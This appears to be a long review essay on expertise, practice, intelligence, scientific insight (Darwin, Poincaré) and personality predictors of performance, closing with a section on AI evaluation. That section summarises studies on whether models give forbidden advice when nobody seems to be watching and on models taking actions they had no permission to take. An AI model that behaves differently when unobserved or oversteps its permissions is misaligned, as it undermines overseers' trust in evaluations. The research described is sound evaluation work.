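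The figure for professions is hard to believe for surgeons or engineers. Few occupations have a measure of skill like the chess rating, hardly anyone records the hours they spend practising, and poor measurement of either one pulls a correlation towards zero. *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* objects that the analysis included middle-school pupils, insurance agents and soccer officials, whereas Ericsson studied elite performers. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a sample that runs from novices to experts should make practice look more important. Ericsson made a better objection to the later analysis of sport, which counted almost any sporting activity as practice, even watching games on television. If deliberate practice works because it has clear goals and immediate feedback, counting hours of television as practice will hide its effect.

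Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, avoided most of these problems by repeating the violin study. They interviewed 39 students in Cleveland, 13 at each of three skill levels. The interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know that there were groups. By 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 8,224 hours, the good ones for 9,844 and the less accomplished for 4,558. The difference between the top two groups could easily be chance, but Ericsson's theory predicts the opposite. Skill level accounted for 26% of the variation in practice, compared with 48% in Berlin. Ericsson had sometimes said that only exercises designed by a teacher count as deliberate practice, so Macnamara and Maitra asked about those too, and again the best students had done no more than the good ones.

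A sample of 39 is small, and nobody remembers exactly how much they practised at the age of nine. In both studies the students recorded less practice in their diaries than they had estimated for a typical week. Still, both top groups had practised thousands of hours more than the third. It looks as though a violinist needs a great deal of practice to get into a leading conservatory, but the amount doesn't determine who is best there. Chess is similar, in that master-level players in one study had practised for anywhere from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000.

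### Does chess take intelligence?

Intelligence might explain some of why one player becomes a master with an eighth of another's practice. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) pooled the research on this question in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, which covered 19 studies and about 1,800 people, according to Medical Xpress (2016). They found that chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, and at almost the same level with general knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in skill. Numerical ability correlated more strongly with skill (0.35), while visual and spatial ability correlated less strongly (0.13), which is surprising for a board game.

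Chess skill correlated more strongly with fluid reasoning among young players (0.32) than adults (0.11), and among unrated players (0.32) than rated ones (0.14). One of the researchers suggests in MSUToday's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* that players may find ways around the limits of their ability as they learn more about the game. A beginner has to work out that a move loses a bishop, while an experienced player has seen the trap before. The researcher doubts that this holds in every field. Among highly practised pianists, for example, those with better working memory were still better at sight-reading.

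Selection could also explain the drop. Rated players are mostly good enough to enter tournaments, so their skill varies less. Under the formula for range restriction, a correlation of 0.32 falls to 0.14 if the spread of skill shrinks to about 42% of its original size. It isn't clear that rated players are that similar, since they range from weak club members to grandmasters, but selection probably explains some of the drop.

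People who play chess have higher cognitive ability, on average, than people who don't. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* puts the difference at about half a standard deviation, or seven to eight IQ points. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* suggests that more able people are more likely to take up the game and do well at it. Chess lessons might also have raised players' scores, though researchers who run controlled experiments on teaching are sceptical that chess improves thinking in general.

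### Early stars and late developers

A researcher who knows a child's ability and practice hours might also want to know how early the child specialized. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers, in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. They claim that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are nearly 90% different people.

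In sport, 18% of athletes who compete internationally as juniors later do so as seniors, and 28% of senior internationals had been junior internationals. If 100 athletes competed at both levels, there would be about 556 junior internationals and 357 senior ones, or 813 people in all, and the 100 would be only 12% of them. But fewer than 1% of young athletes ever reach an international junior championship, and that small group produces 28% of senior internationals. Güllich and colleagues calculate that junior internationals have about 49 times the odds of other athletes of reaching the senior level. As with Terman's search for geniuses, early success can be an excellent predictor, but selecting people by it would still miss most of those who eventually succeed.

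The review's figure for earnings is more misleading. It reports that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large as the first, so the two would be 80% different even if every one of those children became a top earner.

Other comparisons were between the very best adults and those just below them, such as Nobel laureates and winners of national prizes. The best had usually progressed more slowly when young and had spent more time on other disciplines. World-class athletes had played two other sports for nine years on average. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A difference of 0.5 means that about 69% of the top group were above the average of the group below.

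| How the very best differed from those just below | Sport | Science | Music | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More practice in other disciplines | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.39 | no data |
| Slower early progress | 0.43 | 0.41 | no data | 0.56 |

These differences are moderate, and some are based on little evidence. The chess figure compares 15 players with nine. In science, "other disciplines" includes hobbies such as music and crafts, and biographers probably take more interest in Nobel laureates' hobbies than in other scientists' hobbies.

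Selection could explain why early and later performance are negatively correlated among top performers. Güllich and colleagues argue that a narrow sample can't explain this, and they are right that ordinary range restriction shrinks a correlation without reversing it. But selecting people for either of two qualities can make a correlation negative. If a basketball squad takes players who are either very tall or very skilful, its shorter players will be the more skilful ones, even if height and skill are unrelated outside the squad. Likewise, if some athletes stay in a sport because they were stars at 15 and others because they are excellent now, early and late success will be negatively correlated among those who remain.

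So it would be rash to tell a promising young violinist to slow down. The review's explanations for why variety helps are reasonable guesses, for instance that people who try several fields are more likely to find the one that suits them. The review does establish that many world-class adults were not the best of their age group as children, so a coach who picks only the best children will turn them away.

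### Knowledge that nobody writes down

When chess masters describe a position, they talk about openings and plans but almost never mention the clusters of pieces that show up in the recall experiments. Gobet and Simon report that the clusters may be too obvious for masters to notice, or that masters may have no words for them.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*, and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell." His favourite example was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone ride.

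Scientists depend on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, from a Canadian defence laboratory. The design was in the scientific journals, but in his 1974 study Collins found no team that had got the laser working from written sources alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had already built one, and even that was sometimes not enough.

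Part of the trouble was that the builders didn't know everything that mattered. For example, one electrical connection had to be short. A team that copied a working laser made it short without thinking, but a team with only a circuit diagram had no reason to. Once somebody had spotted the problem, they could explain it in a sentence. Cycling is different because knowing the rule doesn't help. An improved written exam could therefore test some of what experts know tacitly, but the rest would show only when they did the job. The difference between these two kinds of tacit knowledge also matters for machines that learn mostly from text.

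### When experience doesn't teach

Experts who can't explain a judgement are asking for trust that they sometimes shouldn't be given. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting bad expert judgement. Another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied fire commanders and nurses who made good decisions in seconds without being able to say how. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen next, and the person must have had a long time to learn them, with quick and clear feedback.

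Chess meets both conditions. Firefighting also meets them to a fair extent, because a commander who misjudges a fire finds out within minutes. Picking shares fails the first, since a share's price already reflects most of what anyone could notice about the company. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes eight years of results for 25 investment advisers at one firm. If some advisers had been more skilful than others, they should have tended to do well year after year, but the average correlation between one year's ranking and another's was 0.01. The advisers were experienced professionals, yet the differences in performance for which the firm paid them bonuses were apparently due to luck.

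Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked these predictions by feeling the patients' tongues but didn't wash between patients, and so spread the disease and made the predictions come true time after time.

The complaint that ability scores leave out experience applies only to work that people get better at with experience, such as chess or surgery. Adding years of experience to an IQ score would do little to help predict which investment adviser will beat the market next year.

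### Left out on purpose, or a different thing altogether?

One interpretation is that designers leave expertise out of ability tests on purpose. An IQ test has to compare people of all backgrounds, and a chess subtest would mostly show who plays chess. On this view, the omission is not a flaw, and anyone who wants to know how well a person plays chess can look up their rating.

The other reading is that ability and expertise have different causes. If so, an ability test would predict poorly even who will become an expert, and adding a test of current knowledge would not fix that. The first reading is clearly true of IQ tests, but the second is only partly true. Chess skill correlates with reasoning, most clearly among young people who are still learning the game. In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, early scores also predicted later patents and publications. But hours of practice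 and a good choice of field also matter, and a person can have either without a high score.

To separate the effects of ability and practice, researchers would need to give people of varying ability the same training for years and see who ended up best. Existing studies mostly look at people who chose how much to practise, and those who learn quickly may practise more because they enjoy it. If ability makes people learn faster, some of the apparent effect of practice is really due to ability. Researchers could also overestimate the effect of ability if high scorers get better teaching.

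How useful an ability score is depends a lot on how much training and experience a person has. A twelve-year-old who has never studied medicine has no surgical expertise to measure, so an ability score may be among the best information available, even though it is weak evidence. A hospital assessing a 45-year-old surgeon can look at what happened to the surgeon's patients.

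## How do people arrive at major insights over years of work?

A hospital can count how many of a surgeon's hundreds of similar operations went well, but a major insight usually happens only once, and it is hard to tell from the finished idea how its author reached it. According to the process claim, test scores have the same limitation. To find out how insights happen, researchers have read scientists' notebooks, given people puzzles designed to get them stuck, sat in on laboratory meetings and analysed thousands of careers.

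### Darwin's wrong theories

In Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, more animals and plants are born than can survive, those whose inherited differences suit their surroundings leave more offspring, and over many generations this produces new species. Darwin wrote down his thoughts about species in pocket notebooks as he had them. The psychologist Howard Gruber used these notebooks to reconstruct how Darwin arrived at the theory, in papers that appear in Gruber and Bödeker's *Creativity, Psychology and the History of Science* (2005).

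From December 1831 to October 1836, Darwin travelled round the world on the survey ship *Beagle* and worked mostly on geology. In December 1835, before he had visited a coral island, he worked out how coral reefs form. Coral grows only near the surface. If the sea floor slowly sinks, living coral keeps building on top of dead coral, and the reef around an island remains as a ring after the island has gone under. Gruber points out that this theory has much the same form as natural selection. In both, a population grows until something checks it, and small changes add up to a continuous series of forms. Darwin therefore had a model of the right kind almost three years before he applied it to species, and his first theory of evolution didn't use it.

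Darwin became an evolutionist after his voyage, not in the Galápagos Islands as the popular story has it. While there, he hadn't labelled his finches well enough to know which island each came from, and he suspected that some of the birds that differed between islands were only varieties of the same species. In early 1837, the ornithologist John Gould recognized separate species among the islands' birds. The anatomist Richard Owen took two of Darwin's South American fossils to be a rodent the size of a rhinoceros and an anteater the size of a horse, extinct relatives of animals still living there. Gould and Owen knew these facts as well as Darwin did, but they did not conclude from them that species evolve. The historian Frank Sulloway attributes the difference to Darwin's genius. Gruber looks for an explanation in how Darwin worked, for instance in his habit of pushing every idea to its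 extremes, from a single small event to its effects over the whole globe and millions of years.

Darwin first wrote about species changing in March 1837, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Darwin*, and in July he opened a notebook on the subject. Gruber's reading is that Darwin supposed for a while that life starts as simple particles, or monads, and that each monad shares a fixed lifespan with all its descendants. When the time runs out, all those species die, which would explain extinction. Other historians dispute this reading, but Darwin clearly soon preferred the idea that species die out unless they change. The Darwin Correspondence Project describes a broader early theory that he also gave up, in which new species arise through a developmental process similar to sexual reproduction.

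He also asked many people for facts. On 25 September 1838, Darwin recorded in *Notebook D* what a young man at a London hairdresser's had said about breeding dogs. Three days later, he was writing about Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Malthus wrote that an unchecked human population doubles every 25 years, which would make it more than 1,000 times as large after 250 years. Since the numbers of most species stay roughly level, Darwin reasoned that hawks, cold and other causes must kill about as many of each species one year as the next. He compared the pressure to "a hundred thousand wedges" that force well-adapted forms into gaps in nature and push weaker ones out.

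The next day's notes are about the curiosity of monkeys. Gruber found that natural selection took about two more months to dominate Darwin's thinking, and that Darwin had already had the idea, or almost had it, several times in the previous fifteen months. Anyone who knows the answer can easily find near-misses, and Gruber admits that describing Darwin as moving towards an idea he hadn't yet had sounds like hindsight. Darwin's abandoned theories are better evidence, because recognising that he proposed and then dropped them doesn't require hindsight.

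### Twenty-one years after Malthus

In September 1838, Darwin had the principle of natural selection but was far from a theory that could persuade other naturalists. *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography* describes the work that followed. He wrote a 35-page pencil sketch in 1842 and expanded it to 230 pages in 1844. From 1846 he spent eight years on barnacles, losing about two of them to illness. He also realized that he had overlooked a large problem: why the descendants of one species grow increasingly different from each other. The solution came to him in his carriage, at a spot in the road he still remembered decades later. Offspring of a successful species do well by adapting to many different places in nature, so they diverge. Gruber dates the satisfactory answer to the 1850s, although branching already appears in Darwin's 1837 notebook.

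Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859. The historian John van Wyhe argues in *Mind the gap* (2007) that Darwin did not hold it back for twenty years out of fear, as many writers have said. A summary from the University of Cambridge explains that he was busy writing more than ten books and was often ill. If van Wyhe is right, the 21 years should not all be counted as work on the theory. Darwin's work on barnacles is a borderline case. He said it was of considerable use when he discussed classification in the *Origin*, but doubted that it had been worth so much time.

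In 1858, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an essay that contained, in Darwin's words, "exactly the same theory as mine." Wallace had reached it while denying that the breeding of domestic animals was relevant. Darwin had spent years questioning breeders, at first to find out what causes variation, and later used their work to demonstrate selection on a small scale. An examiner who marked only the finished theory would have given both men full marks without learning how differently they had reached it.

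### Poincaré on the step of the bus

The best-known description of a sudden insight comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. These functions keep the same values under particular transformations, as a sine wave does when shifted by one full cycle. One night, after he drank too much coffee, many ideas came to him, and by morning he had established that such functions do exist. Some time later, at a geological conference, he was stepping onto a bus and thinking about other things when he realized that the transformations he had used were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. Two more solutions came to him in the same way, one on a clifftop walk and one as he crossed a street during military service.

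In Poincaré's explanation, deliberate work first picks out the ideas that might matter. When that work fails, the mathematician turns to something else, and the unconscious mind keeps combining those ideas until a promising combination reaches awareness. Psychologists call this pause *incubation*. Deliberate work then resumes, because unconscious thought supplies only a starting point for the calculation.

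Gruber asked historians, psychologists and mathematicians what they remembered of Poincaré's essay, and almost all of them mentioned the bus. But the story covers several months, and Gruber divides it into seven episodes, only three of which include a sudden illumination. The feeling of insight also appears to be much more common than insights that are both correct and important. The psychologist Herbert Crovitz kept a log of his own scientific work for ten years and starred every "illumination." They came two or three times a week, which would make well over a thousand in the decade, far more than the number of discoveries he is known for.

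Poincaré told the story in 1908, almost thirty years after the events, and by then he had become a champion of intuition in mathematics. Darwin's notebooks show how much a memory can change over such a period. In his 1876 autobiography, Darwin says that he began by collecting facts "without any theory", but his notebook of July 1837 opens with one. He also says that he soon saw selection as the key to breeders' success and then wondered how it could work in nature. In Gruber's reading of the notebooks, Darwin came to natural selection first and compared it with breeding some months later. Darwin also misdated his reading of Malthus to October. Herbert's *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection* explains that he had cut the relevant pages out of the notebook, and that the date was settled only when they were published in 1967.

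Other famous stories have weaker support. The earliest surviving account of Archimedes in his bath dates from nearly two centuries after his death, and Galileo doubted it because the method would have been too crude for the job.

### Getting stuck in the laboratory

Experimenters can test incubation without relying on anyone's memory. They give people a problem, have some take a break while others work straight through, and compare how many in each group solve it. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled 117 such studies and found that breaks help. They helped more on tasks with many possible answers, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object, than on puzzles with one answer. People who had worked longer before the break gained more from it, which fits Poincaré's account. A demanding task during the break reduced the benefit, but for word puzzles an easy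 task was better than resting.

These results support Poincaré's observation more than his explanation. A break might help because the unconscious mind keeps working, but it might also let people forget a wrong approach, or give them time to think about the problem when they are supposed to be doing something else. The finding about demanding tasks fits the last explanation particularly well. The experiments also use breaks and puzzles that fit into a laboratory session, so they can't show what a month away from a mathematical problem does.

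In the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson's theory of *representational change*, people can get stuck because the way they first picture a problem rules out the solution. More searching within that picture won't find it. They have to drop an assumption, see the parts differently or notice something they had left out.

In 1999, Günther Knoblich, Ohlsson and two colleagues tested the theory with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver has to make each equation true by moving a single stick. IV = III + III is easy, because moving one stick turns IV into VI. III = III + III is much harder. Most people keep trying to change the numbers, because in ordinary arithmetic the numbers vary and the signs show which operation to perform. The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, which gives III = III = III. This takes no more knowledge than the easy problem, but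 the solver has to give up the assumption that the signs are fixed.

In science too, a new picture usually depends on facts that took years to collect. Scientific American's *The Brain Science of Elusive ‘Aha! Moments’* describes how the astronomer William Morgan looked up while walking home and suddenly saw certain groups of stars in three dimensions, as an arm of a spiral galaxy. He had already calculated and memorized the distances to those stars. Someone with the same talent for seeing things afresh but without that knowledge would have seen only dots. Darwin's Malthus entry may include a similar change in how he saw the problem. Gruber thinks the first version is mainly about species and that Darwin, probably at once, rewrote it in terms of individuals.

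### What scientists do in meetings

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings, where scientists presented results they didn't yet understand. More than half of the results were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed the method first, which was sensible because methods often fail. When an unexpected result kept recurring, they began to change their theories.

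Dunbar also counted the analogies scientists used in 16 meetings. Only two of the 99 came from outside biology, although books on creativity often feature distant analogies, such as comparing an atom to the solar system. Most of the scientists' analogies compared one gene or organism with another, which requires knowing a lot of biology. When Dunbar later asked the scientists how they had reached a conclusion, they seldom remembered the analogies. Their memoirs would therefore have left out a good part of their reasoning, even if written the same year.

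Four successful laboratories are a small sample, and without unsuccessful ones for comparison, nobody can say which of these habits made them successful. The insights in the recordings are also hard to trace to one person's ability. In the meetings, one scientist would often supply a fact, another an objection and a third the conclusion, whereas people have to work alone on an IQ test.

### When in a career does the best work come?

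Large datasets, unlike individual stories, can show whether long preparation is typical. The economist Benjamin Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their main contribution rose by about six years during the twentieth century, mostly because young people produced less great work. He attributes this to the *burden of knowledge*, meaning that as a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. He also found that inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialized and more likely to work in teams, as this explanation predicts.

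Physics is a useful test because, for a few years, physicists had less to learn before they could contribute. Jones and Bruce Weinberg reported in 2011 that the share of physics laureates who had done their prize-winning work by the age of 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, when quantum mechanics was new and much of the older physics did little to help with it. By 2000, hardly any laureate in physics, chemistry or medicine had done the work by that age. Longer degrees could have caused some of this delay, whether or not students needed everything they were taught.

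A 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues seems to point the other way. They put the papers of 2,887 physicists in order of publication and found that each physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. For someone who publishes 50 papers, the chance that the most cited is among the last ten is 10 in 50. Great work tends to come fairly early in a career because scientists publish more papers then, and each paper has the same chance of being the most cited.

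"Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact" models a paper's citations as the product *Q* × *p*. The factor *p* is luck and varies from paper to paper, while *Q* is specific to the scientist and hardly changes over a career. If *Q* is constant, another twenty years of experience won't bring a physicist's typical paper more citations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that insight grows slowly.

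The conflict is smaller than it looks. The count starts with a scientist's first publication, after many years of study, and it includes only people who kept publishing for decades. Scientists may also need more experience just to keep up as their field changes. The researchers calculate *Q* from citations, so it reflects everything lasting about a scientist, including a famous university and well-connected friends, which makes it very different from an IQ. A later study by an overlapping team found that a person's best papers tend to come close together, in "hot streaks", so luck is not quite as evenly spread as the first study implied.

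### Can people train mathematical intuition?

The mathematician David Bessis thinks the most important part of this growth happens out of sight. In his book *Mathematica*, he argues that mathematicians build their intuition through years of mental practice. When a proof contradicts what feels right, most people either ignore the proof or accept it without trying to change the feeling. Bessis says a mathematician asks why the wrong answer felt right and keeps adjusting the mental picture until the right answer feels obvious.

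A familiar puzzle shows what this involves. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Algebra gives the correct answer, 5 cents, but 10 cents still feels right. It helps to imagine setting the extra dollar aside, which leaves 10 cents to split equally between the two objects. After that, 5 cents looks obvious, and the next puzzle of the same kind is easier.

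In the podcast interview *David Bessis*, Jaimungal (2026) summarizes the claim that the gap between a beginner and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, is less like genetic destiny than like "compound interest on intuition." Compound interest can produce enormous gaps. If one person's skill grows by 5% a year and another's by 10%, after 30 years the first has improved about fourfold and the second about seventeenfold.

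Hereditarians, who attribute much of the difference between people to genes, can accept all of that and still ask why one person's rate is 10%. Identical twins are more alike in mathematics than fraternal twins, and twin researchers typically attribute half or more of the differences in school mathematics to genes. Willingness to practise is also partly genetic, as Miriam Mosing and colleagues found for music in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 Swedish twins. They also found that when one identical twin had practised much more than the other, the two did about equally well on tests of musical hearing. Tao scored 760 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT at age eight.

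The twin studies are weaker evidence against Bessis's view than they seem. They show what explains differences among people who were mostly taught in the usual ways, and provide little evidence about a kind of training that few of them had. Mosing's tests measured whether people could tell melodies and rhythms apart, but a violinist's practice should also improve other skills. Tao's score of 760 at age eight is harder to explain by practice. A small child who plays with numbers all day gets a lot of unrecorded practice, but plenty of children like numbers and almost none of them score that high at that age. People probably differ from birth in how fast they learn mathematics, and also use far less of their capacity than they could. Teaching Bessis's method to randomly chosen children for ten years would help test this, but no one has run that experiment.

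### The people who found nothing

In the essay *Beyond Smart* (2021), the programmer and investor Paul Graham argues that intelligence is necessary for having an important new idea, but that many very clever people never have one. He thinks one missing ingredient is an obsessive interest in a topic. Darwin and Poincaré certainly had such an interest, but so did many people who are now forgotten because their obsession led nowhere.

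Suppose that 20 discoverers all worked on their problem for at least ten years. If another 2,000 people did the same and found nothing, only about 1% of those who persisted succeeded. To tell whether persistence helped, a researcher would also need to know how often people succeeded after only a year of work, and biographies don't contain that number. They also usually leave out long efforts that failed. Isaac Newton worked on alchemy for decades, as intensely as he worked on physics, and discovered nothing in it that chemists still use.

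Gruber chose famous cases deliberately. He complained that large studies of creativity are full of people who have done well in their professions without changing them. His method is good for showing how a discovery happened, and one well-documented case is enough to refute the idea that major insights always arrive complete in a flash. But the method can't show which of Darwin's habits mattered. To find that out, researchers have to measure traits such as curiosity and persistence before anyone knows who will succeed.

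Notebooks and career records contain things that even a well-designed short, timed test could not capture. The examiner has to know the answers in advance, so the test can't include unsolved problems. In 1837, most naturalists would have marked Darwin's belief that species change as a mistake. The examiner also has to keep out new information that would give one candidate an advantage, such as Gould's verdict on the birds.

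A test can still measure some of what goes into an insight. Matchstick puzzles show whether a person can drop a false assumption within a few minutes, and scores on them might help predict who will do so in research. An examiner who tested Darwin for an hour in July 1837 could have found out how well he reasoned, but would have had to wait until the following year to see whether he would give up his own theory.

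## Do habits and tendencies add to what ability scores predict?

Darwin's ability to reason was separate from his readiness to give up a favourite theory, and psychologists use different kinds of test for abilities and habits. Lee Cronbach drew this distinction in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing*. Tests of *maximum performance* ask people to do their best. IQ tests are of this kind and measure, for example, how many digits someone can remember when trying hard. Tests of *typical performance* measure what people usually do, such as how often they read about a subject without being asked to.

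How fast people can work and how fast they usually work can differ a lot, even on a simple task. In 1988, Paul Sackett and colleagues compared how fast supermarket cashiers scanned items in a short test, when they knew they should hurry, with the speed that the tills recorded over ordinary weeks. The correlation was weak, so a shop that hired the fastest cashiers in the test might not get the fastest ones in everyday work.

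Most tests of typical performance are questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Monteath (2019), in *Cleverness, contentiousness, creativity and curiosity*, points out that these have no correct answers and their scales run between two extremes, whereas on an ability test a higher score is always better. People can also flatter themselves, particularly if a job depends on the result. Even so, adding a rough measure of someone's habits to an ability score might improve its predictions.

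### Curiosity and grades

The best-known evidence that they do is *The hungry mind* (von Stumm, Hell and Chamorro-Premuzic, 2011), which pooled research on students' grades and estimated the separate contributions of intelligence, effort and curiosity. It used conscientiousness, a personality trait that covers being organized, dutiful and self-disciplined, as the measure of effort. The measure of curiosity was *typical intellectual engagement*, a questionnaire about reading habits and enjoyment of hard thinking. Intelligence was the strongest single predictor of grades, but effort and curiosity together rivalled it. The paper called curiosity the "third pillar" of academic performance.

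To deserve that name, curiosity has to predict something that intelligence and effort don't already predict. Psychologists call this *incremental validity*, and it depends on how strongly the predictors correlate with each other. Suppose ability correlates with grades at 0.5 and curiosity correlates with grades at 0.3. Ability alone accounts for 0.5², or 25%, of the variation in grades. Together they account for

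R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of ability and curiosity with grades, and r₁₂ is the correlation between ability and curiosity. If r₁₂ is zero, R² is 34%, so curiosity adds nine percentage points. If r₁₂ is 0.3, curiosity adds only about 2.5 points. If r₁₂ is 0.6, it adds nothing, although curious students still get better grades.

Powell (2017), in *Do Investment Traits Intellectual Curiosity and Confidence Predict Academic Performance?*, found only thin evidence that curiosity is a "third pillar" of academic performance. The analysis behind that claim drew on about 200 studies, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Intellectual Curiosity Predicts Academic Success, Study Finds*, but the key correlation between curiosity and grades rested on four results. Two of these came from the same 183 German students, one for science and one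 for humanities. Counting those students once leaves three studies and 425 students, and lowers the estimate from 0.33 to 0.29. The confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.50, so the true correlation could be negligible or strong.

Estimates of incremental validity also differ. Among 104 psychology students, curiosity accounted for an extra 3% to 9% of the variation in grades. Among 7,207 German secondary students, the figure was 0.5% to 1.8%. That analysis didn't control for conscientiousness, and doing so would probably have lowered the figure further. Powell's own research found about 1.8% for first-year university students and nothing for third-years.

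Monteath pooled 63 studies of *need for cognition*, a questionnaire measure of how much people like mental effort. It correlates at roughly 0.8 with typical intellectual engagement, so the two measure nearly the same thing. Need for cognition correlated moderately with grades, but did not significantly predict them in a model that also included ability and personality.

Curious students seem to do better mostly because they are also able or hard-working, but that doesn't make curiosity unimportant. If curiosity leads a child to read more, and reading improves the child's vocabulary score, the formula counts part of curiosity's effect as an effect of ability. Grades also depend on learning what a teacher has set, so a student whose curiosity leads them to spend the week before an exam on a different subject may lose marks.

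### The personalities of scientists

In a 1998 meta-analysis, the psychologist Gregory Feist compared scientists with non-scientists, and more creative scientists with less creative ones. Scientists were about half a standard deviation more conscientious than non-scientists. Matuschak's *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits* quotes Feist's finding that creative scientists were 0.39 of a standard deviation more extraverted than their less creative colleagues and 0.31 more open to new experiences. The difference in extraversion puts about 65% of the creative group above the other group's average.

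When scientists and artists were considered together, creative people were more self-confident, ambitious, hostile and impulsive, and less conscientious. The artists may account for much of the lower conscientiousness. Still, although conscientiousness helps people get good grades and enter science, it may not be what makes some scientists original.

Feist's comparisons are weak evidence about causes. Success might make a scientist more self-confident, and the comparisons don't show what personality adds among scientists of equal ability. The results also depend on how researchers assess creativity. *Relationships of personality to differential conceptions of creativity*, a later review of 96 studies, again found that openness and extraversion go with creativity, but the share of the variation that personality explained differed up to eightfold between types of assessment. The link was stronger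 when people rated their own creativity than when others rated it. This may be because someone who claims to have original ideas on a personality questionnaire will probably claim the same when rating their own creativity.

In 2007, Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced a questionnaire for *grit*, which they defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. The idea soon became popular with schools. *Much Ado About Grit* (Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms, 2017) pooled 88 samples with almost 67,000 people. Grit correlated with performance at only about 0.18 and with conscientiousness at 0.84, so it largely measures the same trait as conscientiousness. The questions about perseverance predicted performance better than those about sticking to the same interests, and they slightly improved the prediction of grades even after accounting for conscientiousness.

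Grit may matter more for finishing than for excelling. In a 2019 study of 11,258 cadets at the West Point military academy, Duckworth and colleagues found that cognitive ability was the best predictor of grades, while grit and physical fitness better predicted who would complete the first summer's training. Finishing matters in research too, since someone who gives up after two years won't make a discovery that takes ten. But a summer of military training differs greatly from ten years on one problem, and no study has measured persistence in thousands of young scientists and tracked who later had a major insight.

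### What an evaluator has to vary

A language model can fill in a personality questionnaire, but its answers may reflect descriptions of people in its training text more than its own behavior. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) therefore begin by defining tendencies, which they call propensities. They treat both propensities and capabilities as *dispositions*, which are defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if hit hard enough. Similarly, a model could have a propensity to lie that appears only when lying gives it an advantage.

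An engineer measures fragility by applying different forces to the same kind of glass. Voudouris and colleagues write the general case as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the conditions π and the system's properties θ. To measure a capability, the evaluator varies the *demands* of the task, which in arithmetic might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. To measure a propensity, the evaluator varies the *incentives*. One example in the paper is whether a model gives advice that its rules forbid. The evaluator would vary how well the user justifies the request, how desperate the user seems, and whether anyone appears to be watching. The resulting curve shows how quickly the model starts giving the advice as the incentives change.

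The procedure has four steps. First, the evaluator specifies exactly which system is under test, since a model with safety filters can behave quite differently from the same model without them. Second, the evaluator hypothesises which conditions cause the behaviour to change. Third, the evaluator puts those conditions on a scale before any testing, because otherwise "difficult" will just mean whatever the model gets wrong. Fourth, the evaluator varies the conditions and records how often the behaviour occurs.

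*Red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, skips most of this. It can prove that a behaviour is possible, but one success after a thousand contrived attempts doesn't show how likely the model is to behave that way in ordinary use.

Forming the hypothesis is the hard part because, as Voudouris and colleagues admit, nobody yet has a mature theory of which conditions matter. Demands and incentives are also hard to separate in practice. For example, a tight deadline makes a programming task more difficult and cheating more tempting.

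*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured how varying 12 features of a model's situation affected its tendency to do things it had no permission to do, using 23 models and 11 test environments. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model working out how to reach a goal, and six were not. The two sets contributed about equally to explaining what the models did. Strategic features were no more or less influential in more capable models, although there was some evidence that these models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals.

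### Too little and too much

In the item response model, the formula that puts test takers and questions on one scale, more ability never lowers the chance of success. But a propensity, such as willingness to take risks, can help up to a point and then do harm. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the best bet. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and one that is too reckless takes the 1% chance of $500.

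Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question an *ideal interval*, a range of propensity within which a model is likely to succeed. The interval runs from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u, and the formula multiplies two S-shaped curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

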